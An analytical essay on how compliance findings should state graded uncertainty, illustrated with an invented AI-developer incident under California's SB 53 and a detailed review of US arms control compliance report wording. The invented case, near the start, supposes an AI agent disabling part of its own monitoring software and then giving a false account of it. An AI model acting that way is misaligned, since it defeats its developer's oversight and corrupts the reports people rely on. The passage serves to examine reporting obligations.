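# How Audit Findings Should Express Graded Uncertainty About Compliance

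## What does a compliance finding claim, and where does doubt enter it?

A compliance finding is an auditor's stated judgement on whether particular conduct met a particular requirement during a stated period. Accountants who audit companies, inspectors who check whether states comply with arms control treaties, and firms that audit large online platforms under European Union law all make such judgements. Auditors often cannot give a definite yes or no, because the records have gaps or the rule can be read in more than one way. Some of these fields have therefore developed graded scales, which are fixed phrases or categories for reporting how much doubt remains. Audits of companies that build advanced AI are newer, and their wording is still unsettled.

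The requirement can be a legal obligation, such as a treaty article or a statute, or a commitment, which is a promise without legal force. (The US State Department's arms control reports use "compliance" for obligations and "adherence" for commitments.) Both matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The major developers have published safety frameworks, their own rules for testing models and for acting when a model becomes dangerous. These began as commitments. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the text in *California SB 53* (2025), from the online archive of AI laws AGORA, a developer counts as "frontier" if it trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. One that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework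 and comply with it. The same sentence in two frameworks can therefore be a legal obligation for one company and, as far as this Act goes, only a commitment for a smaller one.

It also matters who does the checking. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. First-party audits are internal, second-party audits are done by customers or other interested outsiders, and third-party audits serve certification or a legal requirement. In a third-party audit, an independent body assesses the organisation against stated criteria. ISO includes an organisation's own policies among these criteria, so an auditor can test a company against its safety framework as well as against a statute.

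### A report that may be late

In an invented case, a large frontier AI developer in California uses one of its models as an agent on its own systems. On 3 March the model switches off part of the software that monitors it, then gives a false account of what it did. An automatic alert goes to the engineer on call. The monitoring restarts after forty minutes and nobody is harmed. On 10 March the safety team reviews the episode and concludes that the model deceived the company. On 22 March the company reports it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

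SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The company reported on 22 March, which was three days early if the 15 days began on 10 March but four days late if they began on 3 March.

An auditor who looks into this in June needs five things to make a finding. The requirement is the 15-day rule. The conduct is what the company's staff did, and when. The period is the time the auditor answers for, say January to June, so the finding does not cover October. The evidence is whatever the auditor collected, and the judgement is the step from that evidence to a conclusion. Most of these parts appear on the list of report contents in INTOSAI's *ISSAI 400* (2019), the compliance-audit principles of the international organisation of national audit offices. US government auditors divide a finding slightly differently. GAO's *Requirements*, from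 the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office, has four elements: criteria (the requirement), condition (the situation that exists), cause and effect. Auditors need cause and effect only where the purpose of the audit calls for them. An auditor can establish that the report came late without learning why.

### Where doubt gets in

The auditor knows that an alert went out on 3 March, but not whether the engineer opened it that day or understood it. This is factual uncertainty, or doubt about what happened, and it can remain even when the rule is clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, give the example of a speed limit of exactly 60 miles per hour. The limit is clear, but radar guns can give wrong readings, officers can misread them, and records can go missing.

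Legal uncertainty is doubt about what the rule requires, so further investigation of what happened on 3 March will not remove it. SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company might discover an incident when someone there recognises it as one, which in this case happened on 10 March, or when staff learn the facts, which may have happened a week earlier. The Act gives some support to each reading. The earlier date fits its stated purpose of warning the authorities promptly of emerging risks, and a developer that is unsure can file early and amend the report later. But the state's reporting mechanism has to cover the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company can hardly give those before it has recognised the event as one.

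New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act's 72-hour clock starts when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did. The Act thus settles a question that the Californian auditor has to answer alone, though "reasonable belief" will presumably cause disputes of its own.

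It is also unclear whether the company had anything to report. SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The invented case was a near miss, so it can only fall under the remaining type, in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Two careful lawyers with every log file in front of them could disagree about whether forty minutes without monitoring demonstrates such an increase. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*,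 calls this law-fact uncertainty, which is doubt about how a judge, jury or agency will apply a rule to the facts. For the auditor's purposes it is like legal uncertainty, since more evidence about the event does not resolve it.

When a rule is unclear, INTOSAI's *ISSAI 4000* (2019), the detailed standard that accompanies the principles, suggests that auditors look at the intentions behind the law, consult the body responsible for it, and consider earlier court decisions. A statute as recent as SB 53 is unlikely to have many such decisions.

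Doubt also comes from what the auditor could not see. Suppose the company deletes its chat messages and alert logs after 60 days. By June nothing remains of early March except the engineer's memory and a timeline that the company wrote for its own report. This doubt is still factual, and Muchmore lists the limits of human observation, and of the resources for it, among the sources of factual uncertainty. Every audit has such limits to some degree, and INTOSAI's principles acknowledge that a compliance audit usually relies on samples and that no audit can give absolute assurance. Here, though, the company itself decides how long to keep its logs. If the deletion was routine, the gap is no evidence either way about whether the company was late, but if somebody deleted the logs early, that may suggest it was.

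These doubts interact. Assume for a moment that the event did count as a critical safety incident:

| What the engineer did on 3 March | If "discovering" means recognising the incident | If "discovering" means learning the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the alert | On time | On time |
| Opened it and took it for a routine fault | On time | Late |
| Opened it and understood it | Late | Late |

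In this invented case, the auditor gives the table's three rows probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, thinks the two readings of "discovering" are equally likely to be right, and puts the probability that the event counts as an incident at 60%. The probability of lateness is then 20% on one reading and 60% on the other, which averages to 40%. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the company broke the law is 60% of that 40%, or 24%.

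Recovering the log would move the 24% to 0%, 30% or 60%, depending on what the engineer turned out to have done. An authoritative ruling on both legal points would move it to 0%, 20% or 60%. The factual and legal doubts are therefore about equally large, but the first calls for a forensic search and the second for a letter to the regulator. A reader given only "24%" cannot tell which to try. Baker and Raskolnikov similarly complain that economic models of law enforcement often combine legal uncertainty, factual uncertainty and the chance of detection into a single probability of liability. In their own model, when regulators go after the most egregious breaches, firms lose from extra legal or factual uncertainty but are indifferent to uncertainty about detection. They add that a regulator without the power to clarify the law can typically still reduce factual uncertainty.

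### Probability, evidence and severity

Even a finding that separates legal doubt from factual doubt can conflate three quantities that a reader needs separately: the probability that a breach occurred, the strength of the evidence behind that estimate, and the severity of the breach if it occurred.

The auditor's 40% probability that the engineer never opened the alert could be little better than a guess, made because the log is gone. It could also be a considered estimate, reached after the auditor recovered server records, interviewed the engineer and two colleagues, and weighed their conflicting accounts. One new document could overturn the guess, but it would take a good deal more evidence to shift the considered estimate.

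GAO measures the strength of evidence by its sufficiency, which is a matter of quantity, and its appropriateness, which covers relevance, validity and reliability. Both lie on a continuum. They also do not trade freely against each other, because a large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality. As a rule GAO prefers what auditors inspect directly to what they learn indirectly, original documents to copies, and a knowledgeable, unbiased outsider to the management of the audited body. The company's own timeline does badly by all of these tests, even if it runs to two hundred pages. (How much checking stands behind a conclusion as a whole is what auditors call the level of assurance.)

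Severity is also a separate matter. Financial auditors speak of materiality, and under INTOSAI's principles a matter is material if knowing about it would be likely to influence the decisions of the people for whom the auditor writes. This test covers potential breaches as well as confirmed ones. Size is not the only criterion, so a small fraud may be material because it is fraud.

A breach can have a high probability and a low severity. In a slightly different version of the case, the company concedes in writing that its safety team recognised the incident on 6 March, and its lawyers accept that the Act applied. The report of 22 March was then certainly one day late, but the breach matters very little.

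Suppose instead that the model had access to outside networks during those forty minutes. It might have used them to attack a hospital's computers, and the engineer might have seen this happen. If so, the company had 24 hours to alert an authority, not 15 days, because SB 53 sets the shorter limit for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The auditor has no sign of such an attack but also no logs to rule it out, and might put the probability at 2%. On a scale of green, amber and red, both cases could easily end up amber, the earlier case because it is proved but minor and this one because it is grave but unlikely. Yet a regulator should file the first and investigate the second. Multiplying probability by severity would help the regulator decide where to look first, but the product can't be used to state whether anyone broke the law.

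### What a yes or a no leaves out

In the original case, the auditor put the chance that the report was late at 24%. If the auditor could write only "compliant" or "not compliant", either finding would mislead readers. "Not compliant" would lead them to believe that the company broke the law, when the auditor thinks the odds are about three to one against. "Compliant" would lead them to take the failure to prove lateness as proof that the report was on time, when there is a 24% chance that it was late and the best record of what happened no longer exists.

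The auditor's rule for unresolved cases determines which of these errors readers get. Hall (2012), in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt From Uncertainty?*, observes that when codes and regulations depend on the results of tests or calculations, the procedure for determining compliance can shift the benefit of the doubt between the interested parties. A default of "compliant unless proved otherwise" favours the company and rewards bad record-keeping, since a developer that keeps its logs for only 60 days will do better than one that keeps them for years. A default of "not compliant unless proved otherwise" removes that reward, but it also condemns firms that complied but kept incomplete records.

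Yes-or-no findings have some merit. A regulator must eventually decide whether to impose a fine, and a scale with several middle grades lets a timid auditor avoid a clear judgement. But the auditor usually doesn't impose the fine (though some national audit offices are courts and do pass judgement, according to INTOSAI's principles). Whoever does can turn a graded finding into a yes or no by applying a threshold, whereas nobody can recover the grade from a yes or no alone.

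GAO's guidance is to describe significant limitations in the evidence if readers would otherwise be misled, and to consider reporting such a limitation as a finding in its own right, along with any weakness in internal controls behind it. Even without knowing what the engineer did on 3 March, the auditor in the invented case could therefore report with certainty that the company keeps no records an outsider could use to check whether it met its 15-day deadline.

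## How does the US arms control compliance report word its findings?

The US State Department faces the same problem as the invented auditor every year, with foreign governments in place of the AI company. A federal statute, 22 U.S.C. 2593a, requires the President to send Congress a report by 15 April on US and foreign compliance with arms control agreements. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, the Secretary of State writes the report with the agreement of the Director of Central Intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence has since taken over that role. The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but does not need their agreement.

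The latest edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* came out in April 2025 and mostly covers conduct in 2024. No 2026 edition had appeared publicly by early December 2026, almost eight months after the deadline. The 2025 definitions may change in later editions. The Trump administration noted in the introduction that the report covered its predecessor's time in office, and that later assessments would take the administration's own approach to arms control into account.

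The department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability leads the work and contributes legal and policy judgement, while the intelligence agencies supply the facts. Factual and legal doubts therefore tend to come from different offices, though the published findings seldom distinguish between them.

### The definitions

A country's entry normally has four parts, always in the same order. "Finding" gives the verdict in a few sentences, without the evidence. "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns" describes what the country did, and "Analysis" compares that conduct with the text of the treaty. "Efforts to resolve compliance concerns and next steps" covers diplomacy, sanctions and plans.

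The U.S. State Department defines a "violation" as conduct, including a failure to act, that the United States "has determined is contrary to" a country's obligations under an agreement it has joined. The U.S. government makes this determination itself, without a court or inspectorate. The equivalent term for a broken political commitment is "non-adherence".

A "compliance concern" is weaker. It means the government has "reason to believe that a state may not have complied" during the reporting period, but factual or legal uncertainty remains and the government has made no determination. An "adherence concern" is the equivalent for a political commitment.

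The two grades differ in whether the government has reached a conclusion, and the department does not say how sure it must be to reach one. "Reason to believe" that a state "may not" have complied is a low standard for a compliance concern. The Californian auditor in the invented case, who put the chance of a breach at 24%, would report a compliance concern, and so would an auditor who put it at 70% but still wanted one more legal opinion. A finding of violation does not require certainty. The finding that Syria remains in violation of its duty to accept nuclear inspections cites a technical judgement by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that a building destroyed in 2007 was "very likely" a reactor Syria should have declared.

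The department also uses "concern" more loosely than it defines the word. It puts the evidence under the heading "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns" even in entries where it finds a violation, and in the Syrian finding it adds that the United States "remains concerned" about undeclared material that might still exist. A reader has to work out each time whether the term is a grade or an expression of worry.

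Findings cannot relate solely to potential future compliance, though the report's text can discuss it. If the government expects a problem, it monitors the situation for later editions. For example, Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in June 2024 that includes cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. The department notes that such cooperation "could implicate" Russia's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), depending on what the two countries do, but it makes no finding against Russia on this point.

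### Five findings, from strongest to weakest

The department defines only the grades above, but its wording within them varies a good deal. Five findings in the 2025 edition can be put in a rough order. The department publishes no ranking, so this one is an interpretation of the wording.

| Wording | Subject | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "in violation" | North Korea's nuclear programme | Little about the facts; a legal question about its exit from the NPT |
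| "assesses that" the state is "in violation" | Russia's biological weapons programme | Factual, but the US government treats it as settled |
| "raises concerns" | China's toxin research | Factual (the purpose) and partly legal (where the line falls) |
| No "sufficient information to determine" | China's old biological weapons programme | Factual: what became of it |
| Evidence "does not support a conclusion" of violation | Burma's past nuclear work | Factual |

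The State Department writes that North Korea was in violation of Articles II and III of the NPT, which bar it from making nuclear weapons and require it to accept inspections, when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. It also writes that North Korea is in violation of its inspection obligations today. The finding doesn't need "assesses" or "probably" and uses neither, since North Korea has declared six nuclear tests and its state media have published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant. The remaining doubt is whether a state that has announced it is leaving a treaty is still legally bound by it. The past tense lets the department avoid this question for the NPT itself, but it takes the position that the inspection obligations continue regardless of the 2003 notice. The finding also says North Korea is "not adhering" to the Agreed Framework of 1994 and the joint statements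 of 2005 and 2018.

The US State Department "assesses" that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is in violation of Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and Article II requires states to destroy any they already have or divert them to peaceful use. The verb "assesses" suggests that someone has inferred the programme's existence from intelligence, but the department does not define it, so a reader cannot tell whether it expresses less confidence than "is". There is little legal doubt, because an offensive programme breaks Article I on any reading. The public evidence includes renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weaponising viruses, and yearly declarations in which Russia has never disclosed its military sites. This evidence is suggestive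 but would not convince a sceptic that a weapons programme exists now. Any stronger evidence would have to be in the classified annexes.

**China's toxin research.** Article I covers only agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be lawful or unlawful depending on why a laboratory does it. Chinese military institutes study marine toxins, and China leaves this work out of its yearly declarations. The department concludes that the research "raises concerns". It is unclear what the research is for, and there is also some legal doubt about how much of a toxin a country may keep for defensive work. The entry does not separate these doubts. Iran's biological entry has the same grade but is better because it shows which facts would settle the matter. The department writes that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted public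 health and biodefence work from prohibited work, and that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

The finding on China is also unclear about dates. Its wording is that China "previously engaged" in the activities, but the analysis on the next page dates them to 2024. A reader could easily think that the research had stopped, so a finding should state the period it covers.

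**China's old programme.** The department judges that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated the programme, as Article II requires. This wording is hard to rank against the report's other findings because it describes the evidence and not the degree of suspicion. The department could use it whether it thought it quite likely or quite unlikely that China had destroyed everything. It finds Russia in violation of the same article, but in Russia's case it has signs that the programme continued as well as a lack of proof that it ended.

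China joined the convention in 1984. If the department's dates are right, China ran a prohibited programme for several years as a member. That looks like a past breach of Article I, but the finding does not mention it.

In 2022 the department used a similar grade for chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the department was unable to conclude whether China had met its obligations because of Chinese research into pharmaceutical-based agents.

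The department writes that the available evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, which falls short of finding that Burma complied. It adds that it remains concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work, and refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. The entry contains no new conduct or analysis. No country with its own entry receives a finding of "in compliance", so this is about as close as any of them comes to clearance.

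Firm wording in the report does not necessarily mean a serious breach. Under the Vienna Document, a non-binding agreement among European and Central Asian states, the United States and Canada, governments exchange data on their armed forces every December. Uzbekistan last did so in 2003, and the department states flatly that it "did not adhere" to its commitments. Nobody disputes whether the data arrived, so the report describes this lapse more firmly than possible work on biological weapons, which would be a more serious breach.

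### The alleged Chinese nuclear tests

One dispute appeared in several editions of the report before dropping out of it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. China and the United States are among the nine, though both have signed the treaty and declared moratoria on testing.

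The State Department discusses Chinese testing under "Nuclear testing moratoria" and writes of adherence, suggesting that it would treat a test as a broken promise rather than a violation of law. A statement by a group of NGOs in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) says instead that all 187 signatories are already legally bound to respect the treaty's object and purpose, which a test explosion would defeat.

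In its August 2019 edition, the department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) recounts that the department expressed concerns but did not conclude that China had broken the ban. The US government reads the ban as a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction but allows weapons experiments that do not. The "probably" applies to "tests or experiments", which could include either kind, so the department could have been right even if China had kept its moratorium.

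The 2020 edition was vaguer. The department wrote that activities at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, "raise concerns" about the zero-yield standard. It pointed to extensive excavation and the use of explosive containment chambers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, complained that the wording on Chinese testing caused confusion and misreporting.

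In April 2025 the department reported no new adherence issues in its unclassified text. It remained concerned about China and Russia because of earlier issues and the two countries' lack of transparency.

On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the US government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He gave one date, 22 June 2020. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before, and a few months earlier President Trump had called for US testing to resume "on an equal basis". Liang calls the speech the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that the tests "violate test ban commitments", which mixes the department's two vocabularies.

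The accusation does not strictly contradict the 2025 report. The alleged test took place in 2020, outside the reporting period, and a former senior official told Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, that the government had declassified the information about it. But a reader could learn little from "no new adherence issues", because a government could write that whether it had no evidence of a test or strong evidence that it could not yet publish.

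The certainty of the accusation varied from one speech to the next. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that there was "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion", according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Six days later, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with historic explosions and earthquakes. "Is aware", "very little possibility" and "probable" express three different levels of confidence, all used in under three weeks. Nobody explained the changes, and the statute requires the head of intelligence to agree to the annual report but not to speeches.

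There is little outside evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors, replied on the day of DiNanno's speech that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question, and that its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February it described two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart and far below that level, and said that "with this data alone" it could not assess their cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026).

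The second statement is better reporting because it gives the observation, the limit of the instrument and the conclusion that the limit allows. Someone who read only the first could take "did not detect" to mean that nothing had happened.

DiNanno also accused China of "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, decoupling has reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. At those factors, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in other rock. Liang notes that China tested in granite and other rock. But Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, think the site's salt-lake geology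 is well suited to decoupling. Even without a cavity, a 300-ton explosion would fall under the 500-tonne limit.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region in the same minute. Liang reports that NORSAR thinks the pattern could fit an explosion, but that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

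Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They treat this as inconclusive because Lop Nur is large, China could have used another part of it, and a test deep in a tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

Rodgers and Bermudez also raise a legal doubt, saying that states have never agreed on what counts as a nuclear test and that the treaty doesn't define the term. Liang disagrees, as does Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball says that the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT all understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. If he is right, the only open question is what happened at Lop Nur, but if Rodgers and Bermudez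 are right, China could admit to a tiny chain reaction and still deny that it had tested.

China's ambassador to the conference, Jian Shen, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

To prove that China broke the zero-yield standard, the US government needs to show that there was an explosion, that it was nuclear, and that it involved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The public seismic data bear mostly on whether there was an explosion, and they are ambiguous even on that. By the State Department's own definitions, these data justify an adherence concern, but a flat accusation needs more evidence, which the government may well have. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believe China has run a series of very-low-yield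 tests. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that American experiments between 2021 and 2023, which used conventional explosives to learn what a hidden test would look like, helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data. But Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

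The dispute was still open in September, when US officials were quietly pressing China about the suspected tests, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. In October, Kimball said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

### Criticisms and replies

*The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2020, accuses the department of "offering little evidence". It also notes that the compliance report came out while the Trump administration was leaving arms control agreements and hinting at new nuclear tests. The department answers in the 2025 edition that it publishes as much as it can at the unclassified level and puts the rest in secret annexes for Congress.

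Withholding some evidence is reasonable, since a government that published its best intelligence on Russian laboratories might lose the source. But the report gives outsiders much less to check in its entries on biological weapons, where they have most reason to want proof, than in its entry on Uzbekistan, which cites paragraph numbers, due dates and the name of an unreported military exercise. Readers can't tell how much evidence supports each finding. The department could describe the strength of its evidence without revealing the content, for instance by stating whether several independent sources agree.

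Advocates of a harder line have the opposite complaint, that the department hedges too much. They say "raises concerns" is a way to avoid accusing anyone and has no consequences for the offender. They have a point, since the bar for a concern is so low and the grade so broad that officials can use it for almost anything. But a determination of violation may give rise to legal remedies, and the Lop Nur case suggests the risk of dropping the hedge. China could dismiss DiNanno's flat accusation as a fabrication partly because the public evidence did not support wording that strong.

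The 2019 edition attracted suspicions of political pressure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) drew attention to wording that had changed from earlier years, including in China's biological entry. A change in wording is weak evidence of pressure by itself, because new intelligence would also lead to new wording. The statute offers some protection by requiring the head of the intelligence agencies to agree to the text, but the public cannot see what the agencies first proposed or where they objected. If the department gave its reason each time it made a finding about a country stronger or weaker, readers could at least judge whether the reason was a good one.

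The department also assesses US compliance, and writes that in 2024 the United States "continued to be in compliance with all of its obligations". It reviews concerns that other countries formally raise, provided they are "legitimate", in order "to confirm" that US actions complied, which leaves little room for a different result. The United States did withhold data, notifications and inspections that New START required, and the department classes these steps as lawful countermeasures against earlier Russian violations. They may have been lawful, but if another country had done the same, the department would presumably have examined the legal argument in a separate entry, with a finding and an analysis.

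In ISO's terms, the part of the report on US compliance is a first-party audit, although the statute requires the President to cover the subject, the Defense Department has its own review groups, and Congress can hold hearings. The rest, written by a government that is itself a party to most of the agreements, is at best a second-party audit.

Some concerns stay open for decades. Questions about China's biological activities have appeared since the 1993 edition, and the department has addressed Iran's every year since then. Its findings on the Soviet biological programme date back to 1984. Concerns stay open partly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. States have made only a political commitment to exchange yearly declarations, and Iran has submitted two since 2011, both incomplete. Evidence that would settle whether Iran is complying may never arrive, and dropping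 the concern for lack of new information would reward a country for keeping quiet.

But a concern can stay open for more than thirty years, so the report should show how old each one is. The department mostly refers readers to "previous years' reports", and someone who reads only the 2025 edition will struggle to tell which suspicions rest on last year's evidence and which on evidence from the 1990s. The part of each entry on efforts to resolve the matter doesn't help much either. For 2024, it records no discussions with Iran or Russia about biological weapons. On China, the department reports that it raised its concerns about toxins at a meeting of the parties to a different treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention.

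## Did the "probable" and "likely" violations of the 1980s prove right?

The State Department's current grades don't state how likely a violation is, but in the 1980s the US government described some alleged Soviet violations as "probable" or "likely". The Soviet Union later admitted some of what it had denied, so we can examine whether a few of those findings were true.

On 23 January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on seven suspected Soviet breaches. The Reagan Library (1984) has the covering letter and the public fact sheet, which gave these findings:

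| Issue | Grade | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | "repeatedly violated" | An offensive biological programme; toxins used in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan |
| Notice of a military exercise, Zapad-81 | "violated" | Inadequate notice in 1981 |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia | "almost certainly" a violation | Its site, orientation and capability |
| Encryption of missile-test data | "a violation" | Nature and extent of the encryption |
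| SS-25 missile | "probable violation" | "Somewhat ambiguous" evidence that it was a prohibited new type |
| SS-16 missile | "probable violation" | Activity at the Plesetsk test range; evidence "somewhat ambiguous" |
| Size of nuclear tests | "likely violation" | The pattern of tests; evidence "ambiguous" |

The missiles and the encryption came under SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified and that both sides by then observed only as a political commitment. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 covered the radar. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT.

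The last column has little detail because the fact sheet gives little. For its firmest findings, the administration described the conduct but gave no evidence for it. It commented on the state of the evidence only where it had doubts.

The 1984 fact sheet defined none of its grades. "Almost certainly" presumably outranks the other hedges, but the fact sheet doesn't make clear whether "probable" outranks "likely". The findings on the SS-16 and on nuclear tests carry nearly the same caveat, that the evidence is ambiguous and the government could not reach a definitive conclusion, yet the first is "probable" and the second "likely". The SS-16 evidence is only "somewhat" ambiguous, which may hint that "probable" was meant to be stronger. But a year later Reagan described the report as an analysis of "violations or probable violations", which folds "likely" into "probable". Journalists made up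 their own scale. By March 1985 there were 14 charges, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described them as "certain, probable, possible or questionable", although no finding in the 1984 fact sheet uses "possible" or "questionable".

The SS-25 finding also has a logical problem. SALT II let each side develop one new type of light intercontinental missile, and Moscow had already used its allowance on the SS-24. Moscow said the SS-25 was a legal upgrade of the older SS-13, but the warhead of an upgraded single-warhead missile had to make up at least half of the missile's total payload. The fact sheet reasoned soundly that the SS-25 was probably a new type and that, if it was not, it broke the warhead rule, judging by the only test with available data. In the covering letter, however, Reagan reported a definite violation of "a rule concerning ICBM modernization"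 (presumably the warhead rule) and a probable violation of the limit on new types. The warhead rule applies only to missiles that are not new types, so a higher probability of one violation means a lower probability of the other. The letter should have reported that the Soviet Union had broken one of the two rules and that the government was not sure which.

### What changed in February 1985

A year later Reagan sent Congress an update. Its covering letter (Reagan Library, 1985) now listed the radar and the SS-25 as violations, without a qualifier. The finding under the modernisation rule also stayed in place, so the letter listed two definite breaches that could not both have occurred. The SS-16 remained a probable violation, and the nuclear tests a likely one.

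Reagan also added new issues and new grades. The government called the evidence on whether the Soviet Union was developing mobile parts for a missile defence "ambiguous". It found the Soviet Union "currently in compliance" on the reuse of dismantled missile sites and the conversion of old missile submarines, both covered by the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972.

Reagan gave the reasons for the upgrades five days later in a secret directive, since declassified, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985). For the SS-25, the evidence was new, and the directive called it "convincing evidence gathered from two years of Soviet testing". For the radar, it cited continued construction and "the absence of credible alternative Soviet explanations". The radar's location, deep inside the Soviet Union, had never been in doubt. The treaty required early-warning radars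 to stand on the edge of the country and face outward but allowed satellite-tracking radars anywhere, so whether this one was a violation depended on its purpose. The US government was now surer of that purpose, mainly because Moscow had failed to explain the radar convincingly.

The directive covers 19 issues and uses several grades, including "ambiguous situation", "potential violation" and evidence that is "insufficient to assess compliance". One issue was that the Soviet Union had operated air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time, which might have amounted to illegal testing. The White House wrote that the evidence was insufficient "fully to assess compliance", then that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the rule, and then that in several cases "this may be highly probable". A reader could take any of the three as the finding.

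The most useful hedge in the directive concerns the old missile sites. The White House judged that activity there did not currently violate the agreement, but warned that using the remaining buildings to support new missiles would. According to *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), Moscow had done so with the SS-25 by March 1987, and the finding became a violation. The earlier finding of "in compliance" had not been a mistake, because the White House had limited it to a stated time and specified what would change it.

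### What later came out

The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), published two months after the first report, contested five of the seven findings and concluded that few if any could be proved. It argued that the radar's site was useless for early warning and poor for missile defence, and that its most likely purpose was to help Soviet weapons attack satellites, which the treaty might allow. Moscow said that the radar tracked objects in space, and let a US congressional delegation visit in September 1987. The next month, according to Reagan's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987), Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Supreme Soviet that the radar did violate the treaty. Both the hedged finding of 1984 and the firm finding of 1985 were correct.

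Throughout the 1980s, Moscow denied having an offensive biological weapons programme. It blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, while the US government said that a weapons facility had released the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the military had caused the outbreak.

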